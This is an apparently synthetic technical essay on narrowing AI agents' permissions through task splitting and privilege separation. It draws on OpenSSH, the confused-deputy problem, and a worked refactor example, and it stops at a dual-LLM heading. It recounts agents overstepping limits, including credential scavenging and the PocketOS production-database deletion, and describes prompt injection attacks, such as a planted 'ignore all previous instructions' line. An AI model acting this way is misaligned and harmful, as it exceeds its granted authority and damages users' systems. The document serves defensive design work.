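# Splitting broad agent tasks into narrowly privileged steps

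## Background on agents, permissions and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. The tools let it read and edit files, run programs and reach services over a network. Developers now give agents whole jobs, such as changing a function everywhere in a large codebase, and usually grant permission for anything that some part of the job might require. The alternative is to divide the job and give each part to an agent with permission for that part only. This applies least privilege, an old principle in computer security that each part of a system should have only the permissions its task requires. It is less clear whether real work divides so neatly, because the parts of a large job depend on one another and somebody has to combine the results.

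### How an agent works

The model in an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file itself, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, does so. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

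*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes how a request to fix some failing tests might take six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last output instead of following a sequence written in advance. This makes agents useful for jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but it also makes it hard to predict which permissions a job will need.

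The model only produces text, so its effects on the world pass through the harness, which can refuse a call. The harness is therefore the natural place for a permission check, but the check can only be as fine-grained as the tools are. A call that edits one named file is easy to judge, but a call that runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is much harder, because it can start a script that does hundreds of things. A harness also doesn't always cover every tool. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a walled-off environment with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that tools supplied by outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

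Broad tools are standard in coding agents. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools under the model's control ranged from 0 to 37. But every agent that let the model choose its actions could read, search, edit and execute code.

A model's context is the text it can use when deciding what to do: its instructions, the conversation, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands. Context has a fixed maximum size, and every tool call uses some of it. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of calls for a single request. When space runs short, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A check in the harness that blocks access to the production database is therefore stronger than an instruction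 in the conversation never to touch it, because the check works the same whatever remains in the context.

### Orchestrators and subagents

One way to relieve a crowded context is to use a second agent. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job, hands out the parts and receives the results. A subagent is an agent it starts for one of those parts. According to Anthropic's documentation on subagents, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts without the earlier conversation. It has its own standing instructions and a task description that the orchestrator writes. It runs its own loop of tool calls and returns only a summary, so the files it reads stay out of the orchestrator's context. Any details it needs from the earlier discussion must be in the task description.

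This saves context, but it does not by itself narrow any agent's permissions. Some of Claude Code's built-in subagents have restricted tools. For example, Explore, which searches code, cannot use the tools that write and edit files. But a subagent defined by a developer inherits most of the orchestrator's tools, and the same rules about what it may do without asking, unless the developer sets narrower limits.

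### Why wide permissions are a concern

A developer who starts Claude Code in a folder gives it access to the files there and, through the terminal, to "any command you could run", so the agent in effect has the developer's own permissions on the machine. Inside companies, agents' permissions also widen gradually. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended because redesigning the role would take time. Other teams grant administrator rights to get a pilot project moving and never revisit the decision.

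The obvious safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the requests they see, though this might only mean that most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives stronger evidence from a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. They were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs, but the rate would have to be much higher for approval to count as a real limit. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but still let through about one in nine.

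Anthropic's engineers give four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The most common, they say, is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Agents also make honest mistakes. In a case adapted from the company's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster of computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

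The third is prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent act on someone else's instructions. This is possible because tool output enters the same context as the user's request. An agent that fetches a web page to look up a technical detail may find a line telling it to ignore all previous instructions and run a certain command, and the model may comply. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes prompt injection from accidental damage and worries about it more. He has good reason to, because an attacker can choose the worst action the agent's permissions allow, while the harm from an accident is left to chance.

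The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that they did not currently see this in practice, but that now looks dated. By October, *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, a brief commentary by the database blogger way0utwest (2026), had cited BBC and Wired reports of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI breaching outside organisations, two of them during tests. The post does not establish what drove the models, which may have been pursuing an assigned task too hard rather than a goal of their own.

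Limiting permissions doesn't require settling that point first, because an agent that has no means of deleting a database will not delete it, whatever its reason for trying. The cause still affects how likely the agent is to find a gap in the limit. A confused agent finds one only by chance, while an attacker, or a model with a goal of its own, can be expected to search for one. Overeager agents search as well. Another agent in Anthropic's log ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

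### The PocketOS deletion

The same behaviour did real damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of the reports. It hit a credentials problem, searched for an API token, which is a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created this token to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew that it had "blanket authority"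 over the company's account at its cloud provider, Railway. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental businesses lost access to three months of reservations. Crane confirmed the following Monday that Railway had recovered the data.

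The case is unusually well documented because the provider published its own report. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest of Railway's four access levels. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Its programming interface also deleted volumes immediately, while customers who deleted them through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later extended that delay to the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

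It remains uncertain why the agent did it. As Futurism pointed out, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. Railway confirms both the token and the request, so those facts do not depend on the agent's explanation.

Nobody at PocketOS had deliberately given the agent the right to delete that volume. It could do so because it could read files and run commands, and one of the files contained a powerful token. A narrower token would have helped, though perhaps less than it seems. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of a customer's system they can access, not in which operations they allow. A token confined to staging should not have given access to the live database. But web domains usually belong to live services,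 so a token for managing them might have been confined to production instead, where it could have allowed the same deletion.

In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

### The running example

Most agent work is more routine than this, and a routine job is a better test of whether permissions can be narrow. The following example and all its figures are invented.

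A company keeps its code in a single repository, a store that records every version of every file. One shared function, `fetch_record`, looks up a customer's details in a database. Until now, code that calls the function has supplied only a customer number. The developers want every call to supply a timeout as well, the number of seconds to wait before giving up, and they make this new argument a required one, so that any call without it fails. Programmers call this kind of reworking of existing code a refactor. There are 400 calls to change, in 120 files across 30 packages, a package being a bundle of code that developers build and maintain as a unit. Some other material has to change with them:

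- **Tests.** Some tests call the function directly. Others replace it with a stand-in, which now has to accept the new argument too.
- **Generated code.** A program writes these files from a specification, and it overwrites any edits made by hand the next time it runs. The specification has to change, and then someone has to run the program again.
- **One shared configuration file.** It sets the longest timeout that each package may use, with an entry for every one of the 30.

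Much of this is mechanical, but the right timeout depends on where the call is used. A web page with a customer waiting needs a timeout of a second or two, while an overnight billing run can wait several minutes. The line of code that contains the call seldom shows which case applies.

A single agent with this job, running on a developer's machine, would normally be allowed to:

- read and search every file in the repository;
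- edit any of those files, including the many that the refactor does not concern;
- run any shell command, and with it the tests, the program that generates code and any other script;
- install software and connect to the internet;
- use any credentials that its commands can find on the machine;
- record its changes in the repository and send them to the company's shared server;
- start subagents, which by default receive most of the same permissions.

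The agent would hold all of these permissions from the first search to the last edit, even while adding one argument to one line.

Could each step of the refactor run with narrow permissions instead? Finding the 400 calls seems to require reading everything, and testing them means executing code from 30 packages. How much extra work and error would narrow permissions introduce? Agents working side by side could clash, a subagent could get a timeout wrong because it sees too little of the surrounding code, and the 30 sets of changes would have to be combined into one working codebase.

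## What it means for a step to need little privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege as one of eight design principles. The principle is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means fewer programs need checking when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

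Access limited to what a whole job requires can still be more than an agent needs at each step. The refactor of `fetch_record` requires edits to 120 files, so an agent with write access to all 120 from start to finish has only the access the job requires. But while it edits any one file, it doesn't need write access to the other 119. Dividing the job makes it possible to apply the principle of least privilege to each step, which requires a definition precise enough for privileges to be counted.

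### Privilege and authority

A privilege is permission to take one kind of action, such as reading, writing, executing or sending, on a stated set of resources for a stated period. Permission to write to one file until the current edit ends is a small privilege. It would be larger if it also allowed deletion, covered a whole folder, or continued after the edit ended.

Authority is wider than permission. It covers everything a participant can bring about, directly or through others. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the difference with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file without having the permission. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) noted that someone with permission to call a service, which then updates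 a database, has the authority to make that update. Similarly, in the refactor, an agent that can write only to the specification has no privilege over the generated files, but its edits will change them the next time someone runs the program that generates them.

Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the 1975 principle was about permission or authority. Harm depends on authority, so authority is the better target, but it is much harder to work out because it depends on how every other participant behaves. Assuming that all the others will help an attacker gives a safe upper limit, but often a very loose one. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both ideas for a small programming language. A company is unlikely to have a formal model of its own repository, build machines and staff, so the practical course is to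 count privileges and then ask what authority comes with each one.

The way someone hands over a task also affects how much privilege it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, and the program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files before passing them to `cat`. Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's permissions, but `cat` needs access only to those two files. A harness can likewise put the text of one file into a subagent's task description and accept a new version in return, so the subagent needs no file tools.

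### Where a harness can narrow a grant

A grant is the set of privileges that one agent receives for one subtask. The coarsest way to narrow it is to limit which tools the agent gets. For example, a worker that only adds an argument to existing function calls can have an editing tool and no shell. The harness can also decide whether to allow each tool call as the agent makes it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, favour this approach over issuing broad credentials at the start, because an agent's needs are hard to predict.

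A call's arguments often matter more than which tool it uses. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing rent payment. An attacker can plant an instruction in the notice telling the agent to redirect a different standing payment. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows or forbids whole tools cannot permit the rent increase and block the redirection.

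To measure the difference, Sharma and colleagues took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and generated calls that each task did and did not require. They checked which of the unneeded calls a given set of rules would allow, and weighted each call by how much harm it could do. A list of the tools that each task required allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls by weight. A list that also fixed the arguments, written from the benchmark's own solutions, allowed 0.2%, and five existing defences fell in between. However, the list with fixed arguments allowed an average of 91% of the calls a task required, while the list of tools allowed all of them.

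Checks outside the tools can be coarse in the same way. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for running coding benchmarks in which a proxy controls network traffic. The proxy grants access by destination rather than by operation, so an agent that needs only to download a package from a company's package server may also be able to upload one.

A harness can trim the data a tool returns, for example by having a search return line numbers instead of whole files. When an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent, the harness can also give the subagent narrower permissions than the orchestrator has, which security engineers call attenuation. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a subagent that retrieves documents for a summary should not inherit write access to them.

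### Exposure in the refactor

Exposure is the number of privileges an agent holds multiplied by the number of steps for which it holds them. In the refactor, each privilege is write access to one file, and each step is the editing of one file. A single agent with write access to all 120 files for all 120 steps has an exposure of 120 × 120 = 14,400 file-steps. If 120 workers each have write access to one file for one step, their total exposure is 120 file-steps.

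Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, define a closely related measure that leaves out whatever a step really requires. If Aₜ is the set of privileges an agent can use at step t, and Pₜ is the set that the step requires, the unneeded exposure over the whole job is

Σₜ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|

This count adds one for each unnecessary privilege at each step. The table gives both counts for the refactor, assuming four files in each of the 30 packages.

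| Arrangement | File-steps held | File-steps not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, all 120 files open throughout | 14,400 | 14,280 |
| One agent, each file opened when needed and never closed | 7,260 | 7,140 |
| 30 workers, one package each | 480 | 360 |
| 120 workers, one file each | 120 | 0 |
| One agent, only the current file open | 120 | 0 |

Dividing n files equally among g workers gives n²/g file-steps, so doubling the number of workers halves the exposure. A single agent can also reach the lowest figure if the harness opens each file for its edit and closes it afterwards. But unlike the 120 workers, which each start with a fresh context, that agent may still have text from the third file in its context when it edits the eightieth, including any instruction an attacker hid there.

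Granting access on request but never revoking it removes only about half of the excess. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 artificial workflows of four to seven steps. Average unneeded exposure was 26 when the agent received all the required permissions at the start, and 13 when it received each one at first use. Permissions the agent had finished with accounted for 13 in both cases. Full access raised the average to 117, mostly because of permissions the workflow never required. When permissions expired after every step, unneeded exposure was zero, but only because the researchers supplied a correct list of what each step needed.

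They also ran a live test with a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a mail task. After the model had sent an approved message, a planted instruction asked it to send a second one to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs that included the attack. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The test shows that expiry can stop such an attack, but it can't show how often it would, because repeated runs followed identical sequences of actions.

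The file-step figure also leaves out much of what the workers in the refactor can do. If each worker can read the whole repository to judge the right timeout, dividing the job does not narrow read access. Workers may also run tests, which means executing code, and file-steps do not count that. The results then have to be combined, and an agent that writes all 120 files in one final step adds another 120 file-steps.

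The figure does not distinguish a harmless file from a dangerous one either. Yu and colleagues also give a weighted version, which multiplies each unneeded privilege by a number for its risk. Sharma and colleagues base their weights on whether an effect is reversible and how far it reaches. Reading or drafting within the user's own data counts 1, an irreversible action on money or on other people counts 27, and the cases in between count 3 or 9. When they recalculated their results with five other sets of weights, the ranking of the defences mostly stayed the same, but the scores changed a good deal. The share that Claude Code's auto mode left open rose from 30% to 54% when every call counted the same.

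Weighting the files would not change the ratio between one agent and 120 workers, because the single agent holds every file 120 times as long. If the payments file counted 27 and the other 119 files counted 1 each, the totals would be 17,520 for the single agent and 146 for the workers. But the worker with the payments file would account for nearly a fifth of the workers' total, so a reviewer could start with that worker.

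### Steps that are hard to classify

A one-line edit to a build script, the program that turns source code into finished software, has an exposure of one file-step, the minimum for any edit. But the script will later run on a build machine, perhaps with the credentials for publishing the company's software, so the edit can carry far more authority than the worker's own privileges provide. This edit therefore doesn't count as needing little privilege in a useful sense, because a step counts only if the authority that comes with it is also small.

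Running the test suite has the opposite problem, because it grants more privilege than it appears to. The command is short and always the same, but it executes code from the repository, including code that an agent has just written. That code can do whatever the operating system allows the test process to do. Approving the command therefore limits very little, and the process itself has to be restricted. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a framework in which the operating system restricts coding agents' network destinations, file access, and administrator rights. Its strictest setting allows a fixed list of destinations and makes nearly all of the file system read-only. Under limits like these, and with no access to credentials, a test run could need fairly little privilege. Tests that contact a real database would still need more.

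A search for every call to `fetch_record` has to read everything, which is the widest scope a read can have. The risk depends partly on the agent's other privileges. Reading alone changes nothing, but an agent that can also send data out could leak any secret it finds, a combination Surapani and colleagues list among their main threats. The risk also depends on what does the reading. An ordinary search program can go through every file and return only 400 file names and line numbers. The program won't act on an instruction hidden in a comment, and the agent never sees the comment.

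*Apples and Oranges*, a 2015 paper on application permissions, argues that the smallest set of privileges for a function depends on how a developer implements it, and that the most intuitive way may require many more than necessary. The privileges needed for the search also depend on how it is done. A text search could miss calls that reach the function under another name, and finding those might require an agent to read the code after all.

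### Whether a smallest sufficient grant exists

Even when the method is fixed, a step may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the operations each permission allows. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, the interface programs use to access data in services such as Outlook and Teams.

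Xu compares grants by their footprint, the set of all operations that a grant's permissions allow. A grant is sufficient if its footprint includes every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another only if its footprint lies inside the other's. Suppose a task requires operation a, and the only available permissions allow {a, b} and {a, c}. Either permission is sufficient, but neither footprint lies inside the other, so there is no smallest sufficient grant.

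There is no public record of which operations deployed agents perform, so Xu generated tasks from the tables, grouping operations that act on the same kind of resource, and then used an exact search to list the minimal grants for each task. On Microsoft Graph, the share of tasks with no unique smallest grant was 29.8%, 30.7% or 33.3%, depending on the mode of authorisation. The 33.3% comes from only 24 tasks, while the other two modes had more than 400 each. On Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. These rates describe the two catalogues of permissions, and agents in real use could meet the problem more or less often.

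For example, the task of reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, has more than one minimal grant. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another, which Google labels read-only, allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something by Xu's count. Someone worried about damage would prefer the read-only grant, but someone worried about how much an attacker could reach might prefer the other. Xu scored such pairs on four measures of risk: total operations, operations that change something, services reached, and access to administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs, and for 15.7 to 23.4% in the two main Microsoft modes. Whoever chooses the grant, whether a person or a model, has to decide which risk matters more.

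The ambiguity comes from how companies bundle permissions. If two grants are each sufficient for a task, both include everything it requires, so a grant of only what they share would also be sufficient, and smaller than either. If a harness can allow single operations on single files, there is therefore always a smallest grant for a fixed list of edits. The ambiguity can return when there is more than one way to do the task. For example, a worker in the refactor might judge the right timeout from the code around the call or from the configuration file, and permission to read one does not include permission to read the other.

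Choosing permissions one step at a time seems to add little excess privilege, at least on Google's tables. Xu built 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight operations and chose the narrowest permission available at each step. In 98.8 to 99.5% of them, the accumulated permissions were also minimal for the whole workflow.

### Testing need by removal

Given a published list of operations, one can search for the smallest set of permissions that allows them. But an agent's operations are seldom known beforehand, and *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that least authority becomes clear only when someone makes a request. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a task needs a permission by removing only that permission and running the task again.

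Aletheia checks the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work in a repository, since an attacker can hide requests there. In the main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, to run a transfer program and to connect to that machine. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each time withholding a different one. Every run starts from the same project and instructions.

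Aletheia counts a permission as unnecessary if removing it reduces the agent's access and the code still passes the same tests. It checks access because permissions overlap, so removing the right to read one file doesn't reduce access if the agent can still read the whole folder.

The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the trial and 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 per harmless file. Every run used the same small renaming task and the same model, so the trial is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a job with hundreds of edits.

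A successful run without a permission shows that the task can be done without it, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that the permission is needed, because the agent may have planned badly or run out of turns. Testing permissions one at a time also may not identify the smallest set the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each do the renaming. The task succeeds when either tool is removed, but may fail when both are. Testing 20 permissions one at a time takes 21 runs, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

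The method also depends on tests that cover everything the job is meant to achieve. Suppose someone applied it to the refactor and removed write access to the shared configuration file. Tests that replace `fetch_record` with a stand-in never wait for a real timeout, so they might all still pass. The method would then classify that access as unnecessary, and the overnight billing run could fail because its entry still had the old limit.

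## How programs were split into privileged and unprivileged parts

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before agents existed. A server that accepts logins needs broad permissions for a few operations, while most of its code only processes data from strangers. Privilege separation divides such a program so that only a small part holds the dangerous privileges. An influential example is OpenSSH, free software for logging in securely to a remote computer. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided it.

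### The two parts of OpenSSH

Before the split, the OpenSSH server started a new process for each connection. That process ran until the connection closed as superuser, the Unix account that can do almost anything. It needed this power for only a few jobs, such as signing messages with the server's private key, but a programming error anywhere in the process could give an attacker full superuser access, sometimes without logging in.

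Provos and colleagues replaced the single process with two. The monitor keeps superuser rights. The other process, its child, switches to an otherwise unused account, confines itself to an empty folder, and then handles all the data from the network. When the child needs something privileged, it has to send the monitor a request from a fixed list. A login with a password goes like this:

1. The child asks for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, which are in a file it cannot open. It can ask only once.
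2. The child asks the monitor to sign a digest of the messages so far, which proves the server's identity. The private key never leaves the monitor.
3. The child passes on the username, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
4. The child passes on the password, and the monitor decides whether it is correct.

The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests allowed at that stage. It shuts down if it receives any other request. An attacker who has taken over the child can't skip the password check, because the monitor itself decides whether the password is correct.

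After a successful login, the child has to act as the user, but Unix lets only a superuser process change accounts. The child therefore passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and continues from that state. The state includes encryption keys, message counters and unsent data. Provos and colleagues call exporting it "messy". Compression was the main difficulty, because decoding each new message depends on everything sent before it.

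The new child has the user's own rights and needs the monitor for only a few operations. For example, it requests a terminal from the monitor, which opens one and passes back a handle. In security terms, this handle is a capability, a right to use one particular resource.

### What the split achieved

After the split, about 32% of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, still ran with special privilege. Excluding those libraries, the share was 25%, and the monitor accounted for 900 lines. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000.

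Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that could have given an attacker superuser rights, three of them without a login. They concluded that the split would have contained all five. One flaw was in zlib, an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The result is more convincing because some of the other flaws were unknown when they built the split, so they could not have designed around them.

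The split had a negligible effect on speed because the monitor and the child never exchange large amounts of data. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, and a 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds with it and 1.989 without. Both differences are smaller than the measurement error.

### Finding the split with tools

Provos and colleagues divided OpenSSH by hand. In *Privtrans* (2004), Brumley and Song automated much of the work. The programmer marks a few variables or functions as privileged, and the tool traces which other data could come from them. It then splits the program into a monitor and a child, and the monitor performs the operations on privileged data. Two marks were enough for OpenSSH, and the tool changed 42 calls to produce a split similar to the handmade one. The slowdown varied more than in OpenSSH. It was 6% for a small web server but 46%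 for `ping`, a program that tests network connections, because `ping` had to copy a block of data to the monitor and back for each reply.

The programmer still had to specify which resources were privileged and what the split was meant to protect. The tool's approach could derive a list of permitted request sequences from the program's structure, but if a request occurred inside a loop, that list would let the child repeat it forever. The programmer also had to decide which data could leave the monitor. If one file held both a public and a private key, the tool treated everything in it as privileged until the programmer wrote a function that released only the public key.

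*Wedge* (Bittau, Marchenko and colleagues, 2008) uses the opposite default, in which each part of a program cannot access the others' memory until the programmer grants permission. Its tool records which items in memory each piece of code uses during test runs. Granting the right permissions would be very hard without the tool, because a single boundary inside the Apache web server involved 611 such items, and missing even one caused a crash.

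Even so, Bittau and colleagues deliberately left the security decisions to people, and their first split of Apache shows why. It kept the server's private key away from the part that handles network data, but that part could still read the session key, which encrypts one visitor's connection. An attacker who took over that part and intercepted the visitor's traffic could steal the session key and decrypt the traffic. A record of memory use would not reveal this attack, because the program also reads the session key when it runs normally.

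Their second split divided the connection into two phases. The part that sets up the encryption has no access to the session key, and it must exit before another part starts handling the visitor's requests. It also can't request decryption of arbitrary text, since an attacker could use such a service without holding the key. When it submits the visitor's final setup message for checking, it receives only a result saying whether the message was valid. This protection slowed Apache substantially. When every visitor needed a new session key, the faster of two versions handled 69% as many requests as before.

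Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research works and 61 mainstream systems in *SoK* and found that production software is still split largely by hand, two decades after OpenSSH. They also found that more automation tends to mean weaker security, because the tool has less information about what the program is for. Tools that analyse code without running it grant each part every privilege it might use, which is often too much. Tools that monitor test runs grant only the privileges used in those runs, so the program may fail in untested cases.

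### The confused deputy

A privileged part that acts on requests from a less privileged one can be tricked into misusing its privileges. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system folder, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

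A check for that one filename would have left other sensitive files exposed, and a ban on the whole folder could have blocked legitimate requests. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own permission to write in the folder. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposes that the user supply a capability to the output file instead of a name. The compiler would then use the user's right for the debugging output and its own right for the statistics. The Unix command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` works similarly, because the user's shell opens the files.

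The security company Semgrep warned in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that agents will create many confused deputies. An agent that reads a stranger's web page while holding its user's permissions is in a similar position to the compiler. Capabilities would help, but Hardy's solution also depends on the compiler using the correct capability for each output. A programmer can write that rule into a compiler but can't guarantee that a model will follow it, because a prompt injection in the web page could lead the model to use the user's permissions for the attacker's purpose.

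### Weaknesses at the boundary

OpenSSH's monitor had a small problem of this kind. When the child asked about a username, the monitor returned an account record if the user existed and nothing if not. Bittau and colleagues noticed that an attacker who controlled the child could use this to search for valid usernames, so their version returns a dummy record when the user doesn't exist. The problem existed even though security specialists wrote the program and the monitor accepted only a short list of requests.

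Boundaries that nobody designed for security are much worse. In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) built a tool that corrupts the data passing between two parts of a program, as an attacker who controlled one part might. They tested 39 ways of isolating a component, across 25 applications, and found 629 flaws. Only three of the 39 had none. Most of these applications had never relied on the boundary for security, so the count is weak evidence about carefully designed interfaces. It does show that isolating a component gives little protection if the rest of the program is left unchanged.

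In one case, researchers had isolated Ghostscript, a document-processing library with a history of serious flaws, from the image editor ImageMagick. But Ghostscript could still call an ImageMagick function that copied data to any address Ghostscript supplied. An attacker who controlled Ghostscript could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, so the isolation gave no protection.

The number of functions at a boundary barely correlated with the number of flaws. The data passed through those functions mattered more. One Apache boundary had a single function and 71 flaws, because each call shared a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which pointed to further structures. The boundaries with no flaws carried data in only one direction. For example, a program that sends entries to a logging library and takes nothing back gives the library no way to attack it.

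Finer splits can make this problem worse. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues note that finer splits place boundaries deeper inside a program, where the interfaces are harder to guard. The exposure figures for the refactor are better with 120 workers than with 30, but they don't account for the boundaries. Each worker returns something that the orchestrator has to read or combine, and a free-text report can carry much more information than a yes or no.

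### Bernstein's objection

Some security researchers have doubted that reducing privilege is the right goal. Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail as a safer alternative to the dominant one, and in 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. Ten years later, nobody had found one. He had divided qmail into separate processes with limited privileges, but in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007) he concluded that this "didn't help at all" and attributed qmail's security record to its low number of bugs.

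Bernstein calls code trusted if a bug in it could violate the user's security requirements, whatever its formal privileges. His example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it couldn't read the disk. But an attacker who exploited a bug in it could still change the addresses it returned and hijack the user's web connections, so the bug needed fixing as much as it had before the confinement. He thinks minimising privilege distracts programmers from reducing the amount of trusted code.

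His alternative is a much stricter sandbox. A program that converts a compressed image into a bitmap can run with access only to its input, its output and some memory. An attacker who takes it over can choose the resulting bitmap, but whoever supplied the image could do that anyway. The program is no longer trusted code, and its bugs no longer matter for security.

A 2018 blog review, also titled *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, accepts the overall argument but doubts Bernstein's claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to security. The OpenSSH results support that doubt, because the split limited the damage from flaws that nobody had yet found and so could not fix. OpenSSH also comes fairly close to Bernstein's standard. Each connection has its own child process, so an attacker who takes over a child before login mostly controls only the attacker's own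 session. The isolation is imperfect, since the child can still open network connections from the server.

Bernstein's test is still useful for the refactor. A worker that can write only to the payments file has very little privilege, yet it can put a harmful line in that file. By his definition, the worker remains trusted unless something checks the edit before the company uses it. His preferred remedy, removing bugs from trusted code, is much harder to apply to a language model, which nobody can inspect line by line as they would a short program.

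### Why OpenSSH was easier to split than an agent's job

The SSH protocol specifies the order of steps in a login, so Provos and colleagues could list in advance which requests the monitor should accept at each step. An agent's job has no fixed order. In the refactor, a failing test might lead the agent to a file that no one expected to change. A fixed list would block that edit, and a list broad enough to allow it would also allow many other edits.

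There were also few types of request, and the monitor could check each one using information it already had. For example, it could check whether a password was correct. An agent's harness can similarly check that an edit stays within one file, but it can't determine whether two seconds is the right timeout for a particular call to `fetch_record`. Another model could decide, but a monitor that relies on a model's judgement is no longer a few hundred lines of code that a person can audit.

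An agent job can still have a small monitor if the harness holds the credentials and carries out a short list of operations on the agent's behalf. This works well for some parts of the refactor, such as running the code generator on a named specification, which is one request with a predictable form. Some agent designs go further and copy the OpenSSH split directly, with one model reading untrusted text and another acting.

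The handover after login is harder to reproduce with agents. OpenSSH passed a known set of keys, counters and buffers from one process to the next, and even that was difficult. An agent's knowledge of a codebase is spread through its context, and there is no definite list of what the next agent will need. Passing on the whole context would preserve that knowledge, but also any instruction an attacker had planted in it.

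## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

An agent can copy the OpenSSH split by using one model to read untrusted text and another to act. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design that most later versions build on.

### The dual-LLM pattern

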